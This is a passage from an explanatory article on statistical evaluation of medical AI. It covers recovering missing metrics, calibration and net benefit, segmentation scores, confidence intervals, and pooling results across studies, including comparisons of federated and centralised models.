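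A reader can also calculate a missing specificity from accuracy, sensitivity and precision. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, a 2026 review of diabetes models, lists one study (Wang and others) with an accuracy of 96.7%, a sensitivity of 91.4% and a precision of 99.1%, but no specificity. For every 1,000 people with diabetes, that model flags 914 and misses 86, and the precision implies about 8 false positives. An accuracy of 96.7% means these 94 errors are 3.3% of everybody tested, so there must be about 2,860 people. The prevalence is therefore 35% and the specificity about 99.5%. These figures fit the table's negative predictive value (the share of negative calls that are right) of 95.6%. The table's F1 of 95.7% doesn't fit, because precision and sensitivity give 95.1%. This difference is harmless and comes from a small slip or a different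 way of averaging, but the same check would reveal a large error.

Another model in that table has an accuracy of 84.97%, a sensitivity of 11.62% and a specificity of 98.08%. It found fewer than one in eight of the people with diabetes. The formula gives a prevalence of 15.2%, so calling everybody healthy would be 84.8% accurate. The model's AUROC was 0.8168, and the table mentions a Youden threshold, which maximises sensitivity plus specificity. With that AUROC, the sum at the best threshold must be at least 1.39, but the reported sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.10. They probably come from another threshold, perhaps the default of 0.5, and the model may be much more useful than these two figures imply.

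When a team tests several models on the same patients, the results should all give the same prevalence. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a 2025 review, covers models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. For one study, it lists sensitivity, specificity and accuracy for five models. The prevalences calculated from these range from 36% to 40%, a spread that rounding can explain. However, one model has an AUROC of 0.75 in training and 0.48 in testing, which is no better than chance, while its sensitivity of 0.45 and specificity of 0.87 are clearly better than chance. The sensitivity and specificity may be training results, or someone may have miscopied the AUROC. Matching prevalences don't show whether the results came from training or test data.

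Accuracy and F1 together are a common pair, and they recover only half the table. If *N* is the number of patients, the total number of errors is *E* = *N* × (1 − accuracy), and

TP = F1 × *E* / [2 × (1 − F1)]

If a study of 1,000 patients reports an accuracy of 0.805 and an F1 of 0.316, there were 195 errors and 45 true positives, which leaves 760 true negatives. The two figures don't show how the errors divide between missed patients and false alarms, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 19% to 100%. Sensitivity, specificity, precision or prevalence would each be enough to work out the split, so it is worth asking the authors for one of them.

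### What AUROC, calibration and net benefit add

A rebuilt table describes a model at one threshold, so two studies that use different thresholds can't be compared directly even when both tables are complete. AUROC avoids this problem because it covers all thresholds. However, *Diabetic Foot Ulcer Classification Models Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Techniques*, a 2025 review, notes that two models can have the same AUROC even though one is better at high sensitivity and the other at high specificity. If a team calculates AUROC from a model's yes-or-no answers, the result equals balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Reviewers should therefore be suspicious of an AUROC that exactly matches the average of the published sensitivity and specificity.

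Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures in five domains: discrimination (3), calibration (6), overall performance (9), classification at a threshold (11) and clinical utility (3). The final version of their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in The Lancet Digital Health in December 2025. They first checked whether each measure is "proper", meaning that on average no model can score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. They also checked whether it measures only statistical performance or only the value of decisions and, if the latter, whether it properly accounts for the consequences of each kind of error. Seventeen measures met both conditions, fourteen met one, and F1 met neither.

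For a measure to be improper sounds like a technicality, but ADNEX shows the practical effect. Its AUROC in the 894 women was 0.911. Its calibration, which AUROC ignores, was worse, because there were 23% more cancers than the predicted risks added up to. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the model, which raised the predicted risks to match what had happened, and more women crossed the 10% threshold:

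| At the 10% threshold | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 434 | 414 | 427 |
| False positives, of 460 | 164 | 269 |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The risks became more truthful, and accuracy and F1 fell sharply. Both count a needless operation as heavily as a missed cancer, and nobody who picks a threshold of 10% believes that. Such a threshold means accepting up to nine needless operations for each cancer treated. Net benefit puts this exchange rate into the formula, where *t* is the threshold:

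net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Before recalibration, net benefit is (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.443. Recalibration found 13 more cancers but added 105 false positives, which offset about 12 of those cancers, so net benefit hardly changed. Operating on every woman would give a net benefit of 0.428, and operating on none would give 0. The model's small margin over operating on everyone is equivalent to treating about 13 more cancers among the 894 women with no additional needless surgery. A model is worth considering only if it beats both defaults. Because the result depends on the threshold, researchers plot net benefit over a range of thresholds (a decision curve). For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range at 5% to 40%.

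Four things make up the set that Van Calster and colleagues call essential:

- AUROC, because separating people with and without the condition is a key part of statistical performance and AUROC measures only that.
- A calibration plot, which sets predicted risks against observed frequencies. Single-number summaries of calibration conceal whether the risks are too high or too low, and in which patients.
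- Net benefit with a decision curve, or a similar measure of utility, because good discrimination and calibration don't establish that using the model leads to better decisions.
- A plot of the predicted risks in people with and without the condition. For ADNEX it shows benign tumours bunched at very low risks and malignant ones spread widely.

Reviewers can calculate only some of the missing metrics from an incomplete paper. They can calculate net benefit at one threshold from the two-by-two table if the threshold is a predicted risk and the paper reports it. They can't calculate calibration from other metrics. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a 2026 study of deep vein thrombosis, found that models with similar AUROCs can differ substantially in calibration.

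Kocak and colleagues disagree with the verdict on F1. They argue that AUROC can mislead when a condition is rare, because the many true negatives keep it high, and they recommend F1, MCC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against sensitivity. In their example, where 5% of cases are positive, a model has an AUROC of 0.95 but an AUPRC of only 0.58. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the two areas measure different things, and that a disease being rare does not make errors more serious. Cabitza and colleagues object to AUROC because it gives weight to thresholds no doctor would use. They prefer AUROC restricted to a clinically sensible range of thresholds, or average net benefit over that range. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the restricted AUROC, arguing that it mixes discrimination with utility.

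The case against using AUPRC to compare studies seems stronger than the case for it. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so AUPRC varies between datasets much as F1 does. The concern behind using AUPRC is fair, because a screening clinic needs to know how many of its alarms are false. But precision at a stated threshold measures that directly, and a reviewer can recalculate it for another prevalence. Ranking models across studies by AUROC isn't safe either. Van Calster and colleagues advise against directly comparing models tested on different populations.

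### Measuring outlines

Segmentation models outline a tumour or an organ on a scan. The usual metric is the Dice coefficient, which is F1 calculated on pixels. It is twice the area that the model's outline shares with an expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared area by the total area the two outlines cover. For a single image, the formula Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) converts one to the other exactly, but it isn't exact for averages over several images. If two images have IoUs of 0.9 and 0.3, their average of 0.6 converts to a Dice of 0.75, but the actual average Dice is 0.70.

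Dice depends heavily on the size of the target. If a model draws the right shape two pixels too far to the left, Dice is 0.98 for a square lesion 100 pixels wide, 0.80 for one 10 pixels wide and 0.50 for one 4 pixels wide. Two experts may disagree by that much. A study of small lesions can therefore have a lower Dice than a study of livers even if its model draws outlines just as accurately.

Pooling all the lesions in a scan can hide the fact that a model missed a small one. If a scan has one tumour of 1,000 pixels and another of 10, a model that outlines the first perfectly and misses the second has a Dice score of 0.995. Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein describe the same problem in brain scans, where a model can score highly while consistently missing small tumours that matter to the patient.

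*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) gives the most thorough guidance on choosing among such metrics. A consortium of 73 experts, including Van Calster and Collins, produced it. Users first fill in a "problem fingerprint", which records details such as whether boundaries matter, how small the targets are, how reliable the expert outlines are and how common each class is. A decision tree then leads to a set of metrics. For segmentation, the default is an overlap measure such as Dice or IoU, except where targets are consistently small and the expert outlines may be noisy. The consortium recommends adding a boundary measure, because overlap measures capture little about shape. If the expert outlines are imprecise, it suggests normalised surface distance, which is roughly the share of the boundary that lies within a set tolerance of the expert's. Researchers should calculate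 each metric per image and then average, since pixels from one image are not independent.

A study that follows this advice will report several metrics, which helps reviewers because studies are then more likely to have one in common. Redundant metrics don't help, and Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein advise against publishing both Dice and IoU because the second adds no information. They also report that three competitions between 2018 and 2022 based their final rankings on two identical metrics, which can easily happen when people don't realise that Dice and F1 are the same.

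### The case for simple measures

Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein observe that a clinician may care more about the volume of the liver than about boundary pixels, and Metrics Reloaded lets users add measures like volume for a specific application. If a surgeon needs the volume, the most relevant result is the error in millilitres. That error would be a poor guide for radiotherapy, because a model that leaves out 50 ml on one side of the organ and adds 50 ml on the other has a volume error of zero.

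For classification, Van Calster and colleagues similarly accept sensitivity with specificity, or precision with negative predictive value, as descriptive additions to their essential set. They consider precision more practical because a doctor knows the model's answer before the diagnosis. They make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in a scan, where true negatives can't be counted. F1 may be reasonable for those tasks.

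A measure designed for one clinic's purpose is of little use for comparing studies, because other teams won't have calculated it. The easiest remedy is for each study to report its threshold and its raw counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. These fit on one line, and readers can use them to calculate whichever metric they prefer at that threshold.

### What papers actually report

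Researchers often choose metrics out of habit. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier analysis that found 97 different metrics in biomedical imaging competitions. In 24% of 138 competitions held between 2018 and 2022, common practice was the stated reason for the choice of metrics.

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) counted metrics in 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. The main task was classification in 126 of these papers and segmentation in 221.

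| Classification metric | Share of papers | Segmentation metric | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.4% | Dice | 94.8% |
| AUROC | 54.5% | IoU | 35.8% |
| F1 | 41.5% | Hausdorff distance (largest gap between outlines) | 29.2% |
| Sensitivity | 35.0% | Average surface distance | 10.4% |
| Precision | 19.5% | Hausdorff distance, 95th percentile | 3.3% |
| Specificity | 16.3% | Normalised surface distance | 1.9% |
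| Expected calibration error | 3.3% | | |

Only about one in six classification papers reports specificity, so the prevalence formula can work for at most that share. Probably many more report both accuracy and F1, which together recover half the confusion matrix. Net benefit isn't on the list of reported metrics.

Studies of models that predict risk from patients' records come closer to reporting what Van Calster and colleagues want. *Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults*, a 2026 review, found an AUROC for all 32 of its models and sensitivity and specificity for 25, but calibration was missing from 4 studies. In *Predictive models for post-ERCP pancreatitis*, a 2026 review on inflammation of the pancreas after an endoscopic procedure, every model had an AUROC but only 11 of the 21 studies had a calibration plot. *Hypoglycaemia Risk Prediction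 Models for Type 2 Diabetes*, also from 2026, found no calibration in 11 of 24 studies at high risk of bias. AUROC is the closest this literature has to a common metric, but nearly half the papers on image classifiers don't report it.

### Missing confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how much a result might vary if the researchers had tested other patients from the same population. Over half of the papers that Christodoulou and colleagues examined gave no measure of uncertainty. Among those that did, 12% of classification papers and 1% of segmentation papers gave confidence intervals. The others mostly gave standard deviations, and only five papers, all on segmentation, calculated these on an independent test set. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals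 from companies that submit AI devices for approval.

A standard deviation can't replace a confidence interval. André and colleagues explain that the standard deviation of Dice describes how much results differ between patients and doesn't shrink as more patients are tested, whereas the confidence interval for the average Dice shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of patients. They tried several ways of calculating intervals on 24 imaging tasks, with 19 models for each type of task, and found that reliable intervals needed anything from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric, the task and the averaging method.

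Reviewers can calculate a missing confidence interval for sensitivity or specificity if they have the counts. For example, if a study has 500 diseased patients and a sensitivity of 0.90, Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of 0.87 to 0.92. Calculating an interval for an average Dice score also requires the spread between patients, which many papers omit. Missing intervals limit which results reviewers can combine. The hypoglycaemia review combined only studies that gave an AUROC with its interval, and *Performance of Machine Learning Models for Prognosis Prediction*, a 2026 review of oral cancer, did not combine its results, partly because of incomplete information on their variance.

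### Claims that one model beats another

More than 80% of the papers reviewed by Christodoulou and colleagues claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones. Only 13% of classification papers and 10% of segmentation papers supported this claim with a significance test. The median lead over the second-best method was 0.01, measured in accuracy for classification and in Dice for segmentation. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

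For each paper with enough detail, the team then estimated the probability that the runner-up was actually as good as the new method or better. This can't exceed 50%, because the new method scored higher. The probability depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. Suppose the new model classifies 500 images with 86% accuracy and the runner-up with 85%, and both are right on 67% of images, the median overlap in the team's own experiments. Then the new model alone is right on 95 images and the runner-up alone on 90. By the team's formula, the chance that the runner-up is actually as good or better is about 36%. If both were right on 83% of images, the new model alone would be right on 15 and the runner-up alone on 10, and the chance would be about 16%.

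The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the 43 classification papers with enough detail and in 53% of the 131 segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that a classification paper would need a test set at least eight times the median size to support a lead of 0.01, and a segmentation paper would need one ten times the median.

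These estimates come from a single conference and rest on assumed overlaps, because the papers didn't report the real ones. Repeating the analysis with higher and lower overlaps led to the same conclusion. The error may well run the other way, because the calculation doesn't allow for teams that tried many versions on the same test images and published the best.

Reviewers can also be too sceptical. *Report Supervision* (2026), a paper on outlining tumours that gives confidence intervals, notes that wide intervals around two results needn't mean that the difference between them is insignificant. Both methods are tested on the same patients, and a hard tumour lowers both scores. With 62 scans, a lead of 0.01 in average Dice and a standard deviation of 0.15 for each method, each average is uncertain by about 0.04 either way. If the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.67, the chance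 of falsely claiming that the leading method is better is about 26%, but with a correlation of 0.95 it is about 5%. Two separate intervals can't distinguish these cases, so reviewers need an interval for the difference or the scores for each patient.

Federated studies usually claim that their model is about as good as one trained on pooled records, and a small test set favours that claim because it makes a real loss hard to detect. In the eye study by Nasajpour and colleagues, for example, the federated model scored 2.1 points lower on 600 test images. If the two results are treated as independent, the 95% interval would run from about 1 point in the federated model's favour to 5 points against it. A hospital willing to give up one point for privacy, but not five, couldn't decide on that evidence.

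## When can results be combined into one number?

A meta-analysis is a weighted average of several studies' results, so it only makes sense if those results estimate roughly the same thing. Every study has to report a comparable measure, such as an AUROC for the same outcome, and the uncertainty of that measure, because the weights depend on it. The studies must also be independent, which they aren't if the same patients appear in two test sets.

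The clearest case for combining results is one model tested at many hospitals. Debray, Damen and colleagues (2017) wrote *A guide to systematic review and meta-analysis of prediction model performance* for that case, using the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after coronary bypass surgery. A more recent review, *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure*, pooled AUROCs for a model only if it had been externally validated on at least three independent datasets. This kind of average estimates how well the model will rank patients elsewhere. Many reviews of medical AI instead average results from different models, which summarizes typical published performance but doesn't estimate how well any particular model will perform in a hospital.

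### Two AUROCs, three averages

Suppose one study reports an AUROC of 0.80 and another 0.95, each with a standard error of 0.02 (a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.04). Because the standard errors are equal, the studies get equal weight, and the average is 0.875.

However, an AUROC can't exceed 1, so results near the top are squeezed together. An error of 0.02 is a tenth of the distance from 0.80 to 1 but two fifths of the distance from 0.95. Reviewers therefore usually pool on the logit scale, which has no ceiling: logit(A) = ln[A/(1 − A)]. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, used simulations to check which scale suits the usual assumption that true performance varies normally between studies. The standard error has to move to the new scale as well, with a formula that appears in *External validation, update and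 development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia*:

SE(logit A) = SE(A) / [A × (1 − A)]

On the logit scale, the AUROC of 0.80 becomes 1.39 with a standard error of 0.125, and the AUROC of 0.95 becomes 2.94 with a standard error of 0.42. If both studies estimate one true value, each gets a weight of 1/SE², which is 64 for the lower result and 5.6 for the higher. The weighted mean is 1.51, which converts back to an AUROC of 0.82.

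But two results this far apart almost certainly don't estimate one true value. A random-effects model allows each study its own true AUROC and estimates the variance between those true values, τ². With only two studies, τ² is the squared gap between the results minus the sum of their squared standard errors, all divided by two: (2.43 − 0.19)/2, or 1.12. Each study's weight becomes 1/(SE² + τ²), and because τ² is much larger than either squared standard error, the weights are nearly equal again.

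| Method | Weight on 0.80 | Weight on 0.95 | Pooled AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scale, one true value | 50% | 50% | 0.875 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Logit scale, one true value | 92% | 8% | 0.82 | 0.78 to 0.85 |
| Logit scale, random effects | 53% | 47% | 0.89 | 0.64 to 0.97 |

Even the last interval is too narrow, because it treats τ² as known when two studies can barely estimate it. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a review of models that predict whether fertility treatment will end in a birth, uses the Hartung–Knapp method, which widens intervals when there are few studies. For these two studies, that method gives an interval from almost 0 to almost 1. A reviewer should report both results and look for why they differ.

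Reviews often summarise disagreement with I², the share of the variation in results that chance doesn't explain. I² is 92% here. It rises with the size of the studies as well as with their disagreement, so very large studies can have a high I² even when their AUROCs differ by an unimportant 0.01. τ is a better guide to how much performance really varies.

### When the standard error is missing

A published confidence interval is enough to recover the standard error: take the logits of both limits and divide the difference by 3.92. If there is no interval, reviewers can use the Hanley–McNeil approximation. It needs the AUROC (*A*), the number of patients with the condition (*n*₁) and the number without it (*n*₀):

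SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

For an AUROC of 0.80 in 1,000 patients, the standard error is 0.014 if 500 of them have the condition and 0.038 if only 50 do. *Predictive models for post-ERCP pancreatitis* calculated standard errors from only the AUROC and the total number of patients. The usual formula for doing this, √[A(1 − A)/n], gives 0.013 either way. For the study with 50 cases, that is a third of the correct value, so the study would get about nine times too much weight in an analysis that assumes all the studies share one true value. The error matters for that review because pancreatitis follows only a minority of ERCP procedures.

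*Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) calculated standard errors from reported confidence intervals where it could and approximated them with the Hanley–McNeil formula elsewhere, then compared the pooled results of the two groups. Any review that approximates standard errors could add this check with little extra work.

### What to expect in the next hospital

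The confidence interval around a pooled AUROC is about the average, and it shrinks as studies accumulate. A hospital thinking of adopting a model needs to know how far its own result might be from that average. A prediction interval estimates the range for the true performance in a new setting:

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here μ is the pooled logit, SE is its standard error, and *t* comes from the t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of studies minus two. The formula therefore needs at least three studies, and with only three the interval is very wide. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) tests a newer method on simulated sets of five and ten studies, where the available methods perform worst.

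The two kinds of interval can lead to different decisions. *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2019) reanalyses three trials of chest-compression-only resuscitation, in which the pooled risk ratio for survival was 1.215 (95% interval 1.009 to 1.464). The interval for the average effect excluded 1, which means no effect, but every prediction interval that the researchers calculated included it. The usual estimate of τ² was zero, but with only three trials that is weak evidence that the trials agree.

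### Sensitivity and specificity together

Averaging accuracies is also misleading when studies use different decision thresholds, even if prevalence is the same. Suppose two teams test the same model, one at a low threshold (sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.60) and the other at a high one (sensitivity 0.60, specificity 0.95). If 10% of patients in both studies are ill, the accuracies are 63.5% and 91.5%, although the model is equally good at telling ill patients from the rest in both. The average, 77.5%, is not the model's accuracy at either threshold.

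Averaging sensitivity and specificity separately doesn't help either, because it makes the model look worse than it is at any threshold. Both averages come to 0.775, although a threshold between the two would probably give about 0.84 for each.

The standard remedy is the bivariate random-effects model. It starts from each study's two-by-two table, which reviewers may have to rebuild. *Hierarchical multinomial processing tree models for meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies* (2023) sets out the notation. The true positives in study *i* follow a binomial distribution with that study's true sensitivity, and the true negatives follow one with its true specificity. Across studies, the logits of the two vary together:

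(logit sensitivityᵢ, logit specificityᵢ) ~ bivariate normal, with means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations τ₁ and τ₂, and correlation ρ

The correlation is usually negative when studies use different thresholds. Reviewers can use the five estimated quantities to draw a summary point, a region around it where a new study's true values would probably fall, and a summary curve. If the thresholds vary a lot, the curve is more useful than the point, because the point corresponds to an average threshold that perhaps nobody used. Five quantities are a lot to estimate from four or five studies.

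### Several results from one paper

AI papers often violate the independence requirement. One team may report eight algorithms at three thresholds on the same patients, and averaging all 24 results would count that paper 24 times. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* allows each study at most one estimate per analysis and chooses it by a rule, such as the earliest point in treatment at which the model makes a prediction. Multilevel models can instead keep all the results by adding a level for the study they came from.

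Taking each paper's best result keeps one estimate per study but biases it upwards. If a team tests ten equally good models with a true AUROC of 0.80 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best result will be about 0.83 on average. The bias is smaller if all ten models are tested on the same patients, because their errors are then correlated.

Overlap between studies is harder to see when they use public datasets, since separate teams can test on the same patients. Pooling two independent studies, each with a standard error of 0.02, gives a standard error of 0.014. If both studies used the same test set and their models made much the same mistakes, the true uncertainty stays near 0.02 because the second study adds almost no information.

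### Generative AI against physicians

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of generative AI, mostly chatbots, on diagnostic tasks. The models were right 52.1% of the time (95% interval 47.0% to 57.1%). Physicians overall were 9.9 percentage points better (−2.3 to 22.0), trainees and residents 0.6 points better (−14.5 to 15.7), and more senior doctors 15.8 points better (4.4 to 27.1).

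The review's search ended in June 2024, and 54 of its 83 articles tested GPT-4 and 40 tested GPT-3.5, so its figures are out of date. It is still a good example of how an average can hide differences between studies. Test sets ranged from 6 cases to 751. Most tasks asked for a diagnosis in free text, but 15 articles offered a choice of answers, so a model could get some right by guessing. One preprint ran twelve models on the same 80 radiology cases, and the review's methods section doesn't mention adjusting for that kind of overlap. If an article tried several prompts with one model, the reviewers averaged the results. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* criticises the review for not analysing prompts, though it adds that most of the studies hadn't reported them in a standard way.

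Takita and colleagues describe the heterogeneity with an R² of 45.2%, the share of the variation between studies that factors such as specialty and task explain. R² can be 45% whether true accuracies run from 20% to 85% or from 50% to 55%. The article gives no I² and no prediction interval, so a reader can't tell how far a new study might fall from the pooled accuracy of 52%.

The comparison with physicians is also weak because only 17 of the 83 studies tested physicians, so much of the AI average comes from cases that no physician in the analysis attempted. The regression adjusts for specialty and type of task but can't adjust for how hard the cases were. The finding of "no significant difference" between AI and trainees is compatible with the trainees being 15 points better or 14 points worse.

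Of the 83 studies, 63 were at high risk of bias, largely because of small test sets and undisclosed training data. Takita and colleagues report that restricting the analysis to low-risk studies changed little, citing a p-value of 0.069 for the comparison with physicians, compared with 0.10 for all the studies. A p-value depends on the number of studies, so the size of the gap in the low-risk group would be better evidence. The firmest finding is that models from 2023 and early 2024 did worse than senior doctors on published test cases.

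### Federated models against pooled records

*Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality* (Tahir, Jung and colleagues, 2025) includes a meta-analysis, which the eye review lacked. The team found nine studies that trained both a federated and a centralised model to predict death. The pooled AUROC was 0.81 for the federated models (0.76 to 0.85, I² 78%) and 0.82 for the centralised ones (0.77 to 0.86, I² 72%), and the team concludes that the two perform similarly.

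That conclusion may be right, but the pooled figures are poor evidence for it. The nine studies predicted death over periods ranging from 24 hours to 30 days, in intensive care, emergency departments, COVID-19 wards and surgery. Two of them used the same public intensive-care dataset, and one study supplied 87% of the review's more than 1.4 million participants. Four of the nine were at high risk of bias, and none had external validation or reported calibration. The review gives no prediction interval. If the studies had roughly equal weight, the published confidence interval and I² would imply a prediction interval of about 0.61 to 0.92 for a federated model in a new setting.

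The more basic problem is that Tahir and colleagues pooled the centralised and federated models separately. If the two averages are treated as independent, the difference of 0.01 has an interval from about 0.07 in favour of centralised training to 0.05 in favour of federated training. Most of that width comes from variation between the nine settings, which are the same for both models. The reviewers should have calculated the difference within each study, with a standard error that reflects the shared test patients, and then pooled the nine differences, which would have cancelled much of that variation.

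Four papers illustrate such differences. *Performance of federated learning-based models in the Dutch TAVI population* used records from all 16 Dutch hospitals that replace heart valves by catheter. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* predicted four outcomes in people with HIV. *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular Canal* (2026) used dental X-rays to assess how close a wisdom tooth is to the nerve canal. *Med-MMFL* (2026) is a benchmark that compares several federated algorithms.

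| Task | Centralised AUROC | Federated AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days of valve replacement | 0.68 | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| HIV: death within 1 year | 0.762 | 0.758 | −0.004 |
| HIV: death within 3 years | 0.743 | 0.744 | +0.001 |
| HIV: tuberculosis | 0.848 | 0.844 | −0.004 |
| HIV: cancer | 0.779 | 0.784 | +0.005 |
| Wisdom tooth and nerve canal | 0.831 | 0.757 | −0.074 |
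| Chest X-rays, best federated algorithm | 0.924 | 0.848 | −0.076 |
| Chest X-rays, worst federated algorithm | 0.924 | 0.712 | −0.212 |

These examples are not a systematic sample. Federation barely reduced performance in the models built on patient records but reduced it considerably in both imaging studies, so an average across all of them would mislead readers interested in either type. In the last two rows, the result also depends heavily on which algorithm a reviewer extracts.

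The difference between two methods is a fair comparison only if both were trained and tested with equal care. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026), a simulation of hospital deaths, trained the same network on the pooled records, matched the corrections for rare outcomes, and tested everything on the same patients within each random seed. It repeated the main experiments with different seeds, but a reviewer should still enter only one difference per dataset, because new seeds don't add patients.

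Comparisons with local models, which each hospital trains on its own data, vary even more. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated and local models across 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federation raised AUROC by an average of 0.002 for logistic regression and 0.060 for a neural network, and the significant gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. A pooled gain would mostly reflect how many small hospitals the studies included, so it would be more useful to plot the gain against hospital size.

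### Summaries without pooling

When studies are too different to average, reviewers can still summarise them systematically. They group studies by question and metric before looking at the results, list each study's difference in its original units next to its risk of bias, and give the median and range for each group. Without that structure, a narrative synthesis can easily replace numbers with descriptions. For example, Gulati and colleagues' table of findings has entries such as "Comparable AUC" instead of the two AUC values.

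Counting how many studies favour each method is little better. In a 2025 cancer review, Ankolekar, Boie and colleagues found that federated learning outperformed centralised learning in 15 of 25 studies. If each comparison were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time. A lead of 0.001 also counts the same as a lead of 0.1.

Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) handled the problem much better in *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models*. They collected 160 articles with 8,149 comparisons and decided against a meta-analysis because the data were too heterogeneous. Instead, they calculated the difference in performance between the models in each pair and grouped the results by disease area, task and metric. Grouping was necessary because the median accuracy of centralised diagnostic models was 0.853 in oncology and 0.710 in psychiatry.

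Their headline figures, however, combine all disease areas. Centralised models were ahead in 78% of 1,089 comparisons of accuracy but only 51% of 1,063 comparisons of AUROC. Diniz and colleagues infer that decentralised training preserves a model's ranking of patients but harms its decisions at a threshold. That is plausible, but the gap could also arise because some articles report only one of the two metrics. Counting only articles that report both would test this.

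The comparisons aren't independent either. One article supplied 1,309 of them, about 16%. Leaving out the biggest contributors generally moved the percentages by less than ten points, which is reassuring about those articles, but the remaining comparisons still aren't independent because the average article contributes about 51.

Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026) already treat these numbers as settled. In *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*, they cite both reviews as evidence that federation has "a real but small cost". Part of that evidence is a median difference of 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points from Diniz and colleagues, which covers only comparisons in which both models scored at least 0.80 and the centralised one was ahead. Diniz and colleagues put comparisons in which only the decentralised model fell below 0.80 in a separate group, which made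 up as much as 18% of the total for some metrics. For sensitivity, the median difference in that group was 16 points.

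## What difference does it make whether the data are public or private?

A gap of one percentage point between two models means little if some of the test patients were also in the training data. Whether a reviewer can detect this overlap depends largely on who can see the data. Outside researchers can obtain a public dataset by downloading it or signing an agreement with its owner, while a private dataset stays with the hospital or company that collected it. Many studies in medical AI use both.

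### What each kind of data is good for

Early research on COVID-19 allows a rough comparison of public and private data, because about half the papers used each. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, reviewed models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers, kept 415 after screening titles and abstracts and 319 after screening full texts, and examined in detail the 61 that documented their methods well enough (62 in the 2021 journal version). Of the 61, 32 used public data and 32 used private data, including three that used both. They judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

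The reviewers could rarely judge the diagnoses in public data. They rated the risk of bias in the outcome as unclear for 27 of the 32 papers with public data, because the researchers had adopted labels assigned by the people who compiled the datasets. They rated the risk as low for 23 of the 32 papers with private data, because a laboratory test had confirmed the infections. They rated it as high for seven and unclear for two.

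These ratings probably make the private data look somewhat better than they are. A reviewer can't check a hospital's statement that it confirmed its cases by laboratory test. Nobody outside the hospital can look for mislabeled scans, repeated patients or odd exclusions, while anyone can see the gaps in public data.

Anyone could contribute images to some of the public COVID-19 collections, so it was impossible to know whether the patients had the disease. Several studies also used children as the comparison group, so a model could score well by telling children's chests from adults'. Of the 37 deep-learning papers, 26 didn't report the demographics of their training and test groups. Federated studies of patient records also often leave out descriptions of their data. *Federated and Distributed Learning Applications for Electronic Health Records* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) counted 72 studies,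 of which 45 used public data and only 28 gave a descriptive analysis of their data. The STANDING Together recommendations cover how to document who is in a health dataset.

Private data can represent clinical practice better than public data, because a hospital's own records reflect the scanners, referral habits and mix of patients that a model would have to handle there. That advantage applies only to similar hospitals. In the COVID-19 review, 21 of the 32 papers with private data used patients from mainland China.

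The main strength of public data is that other people can test the same model, or a rival one, on the same patients. They can also check the data for mistakes. Every audit described below relied on access to the images. Private datasets may contain just as many duplicates, but outsiders cannot check for them.

### A good average can hide a bad result

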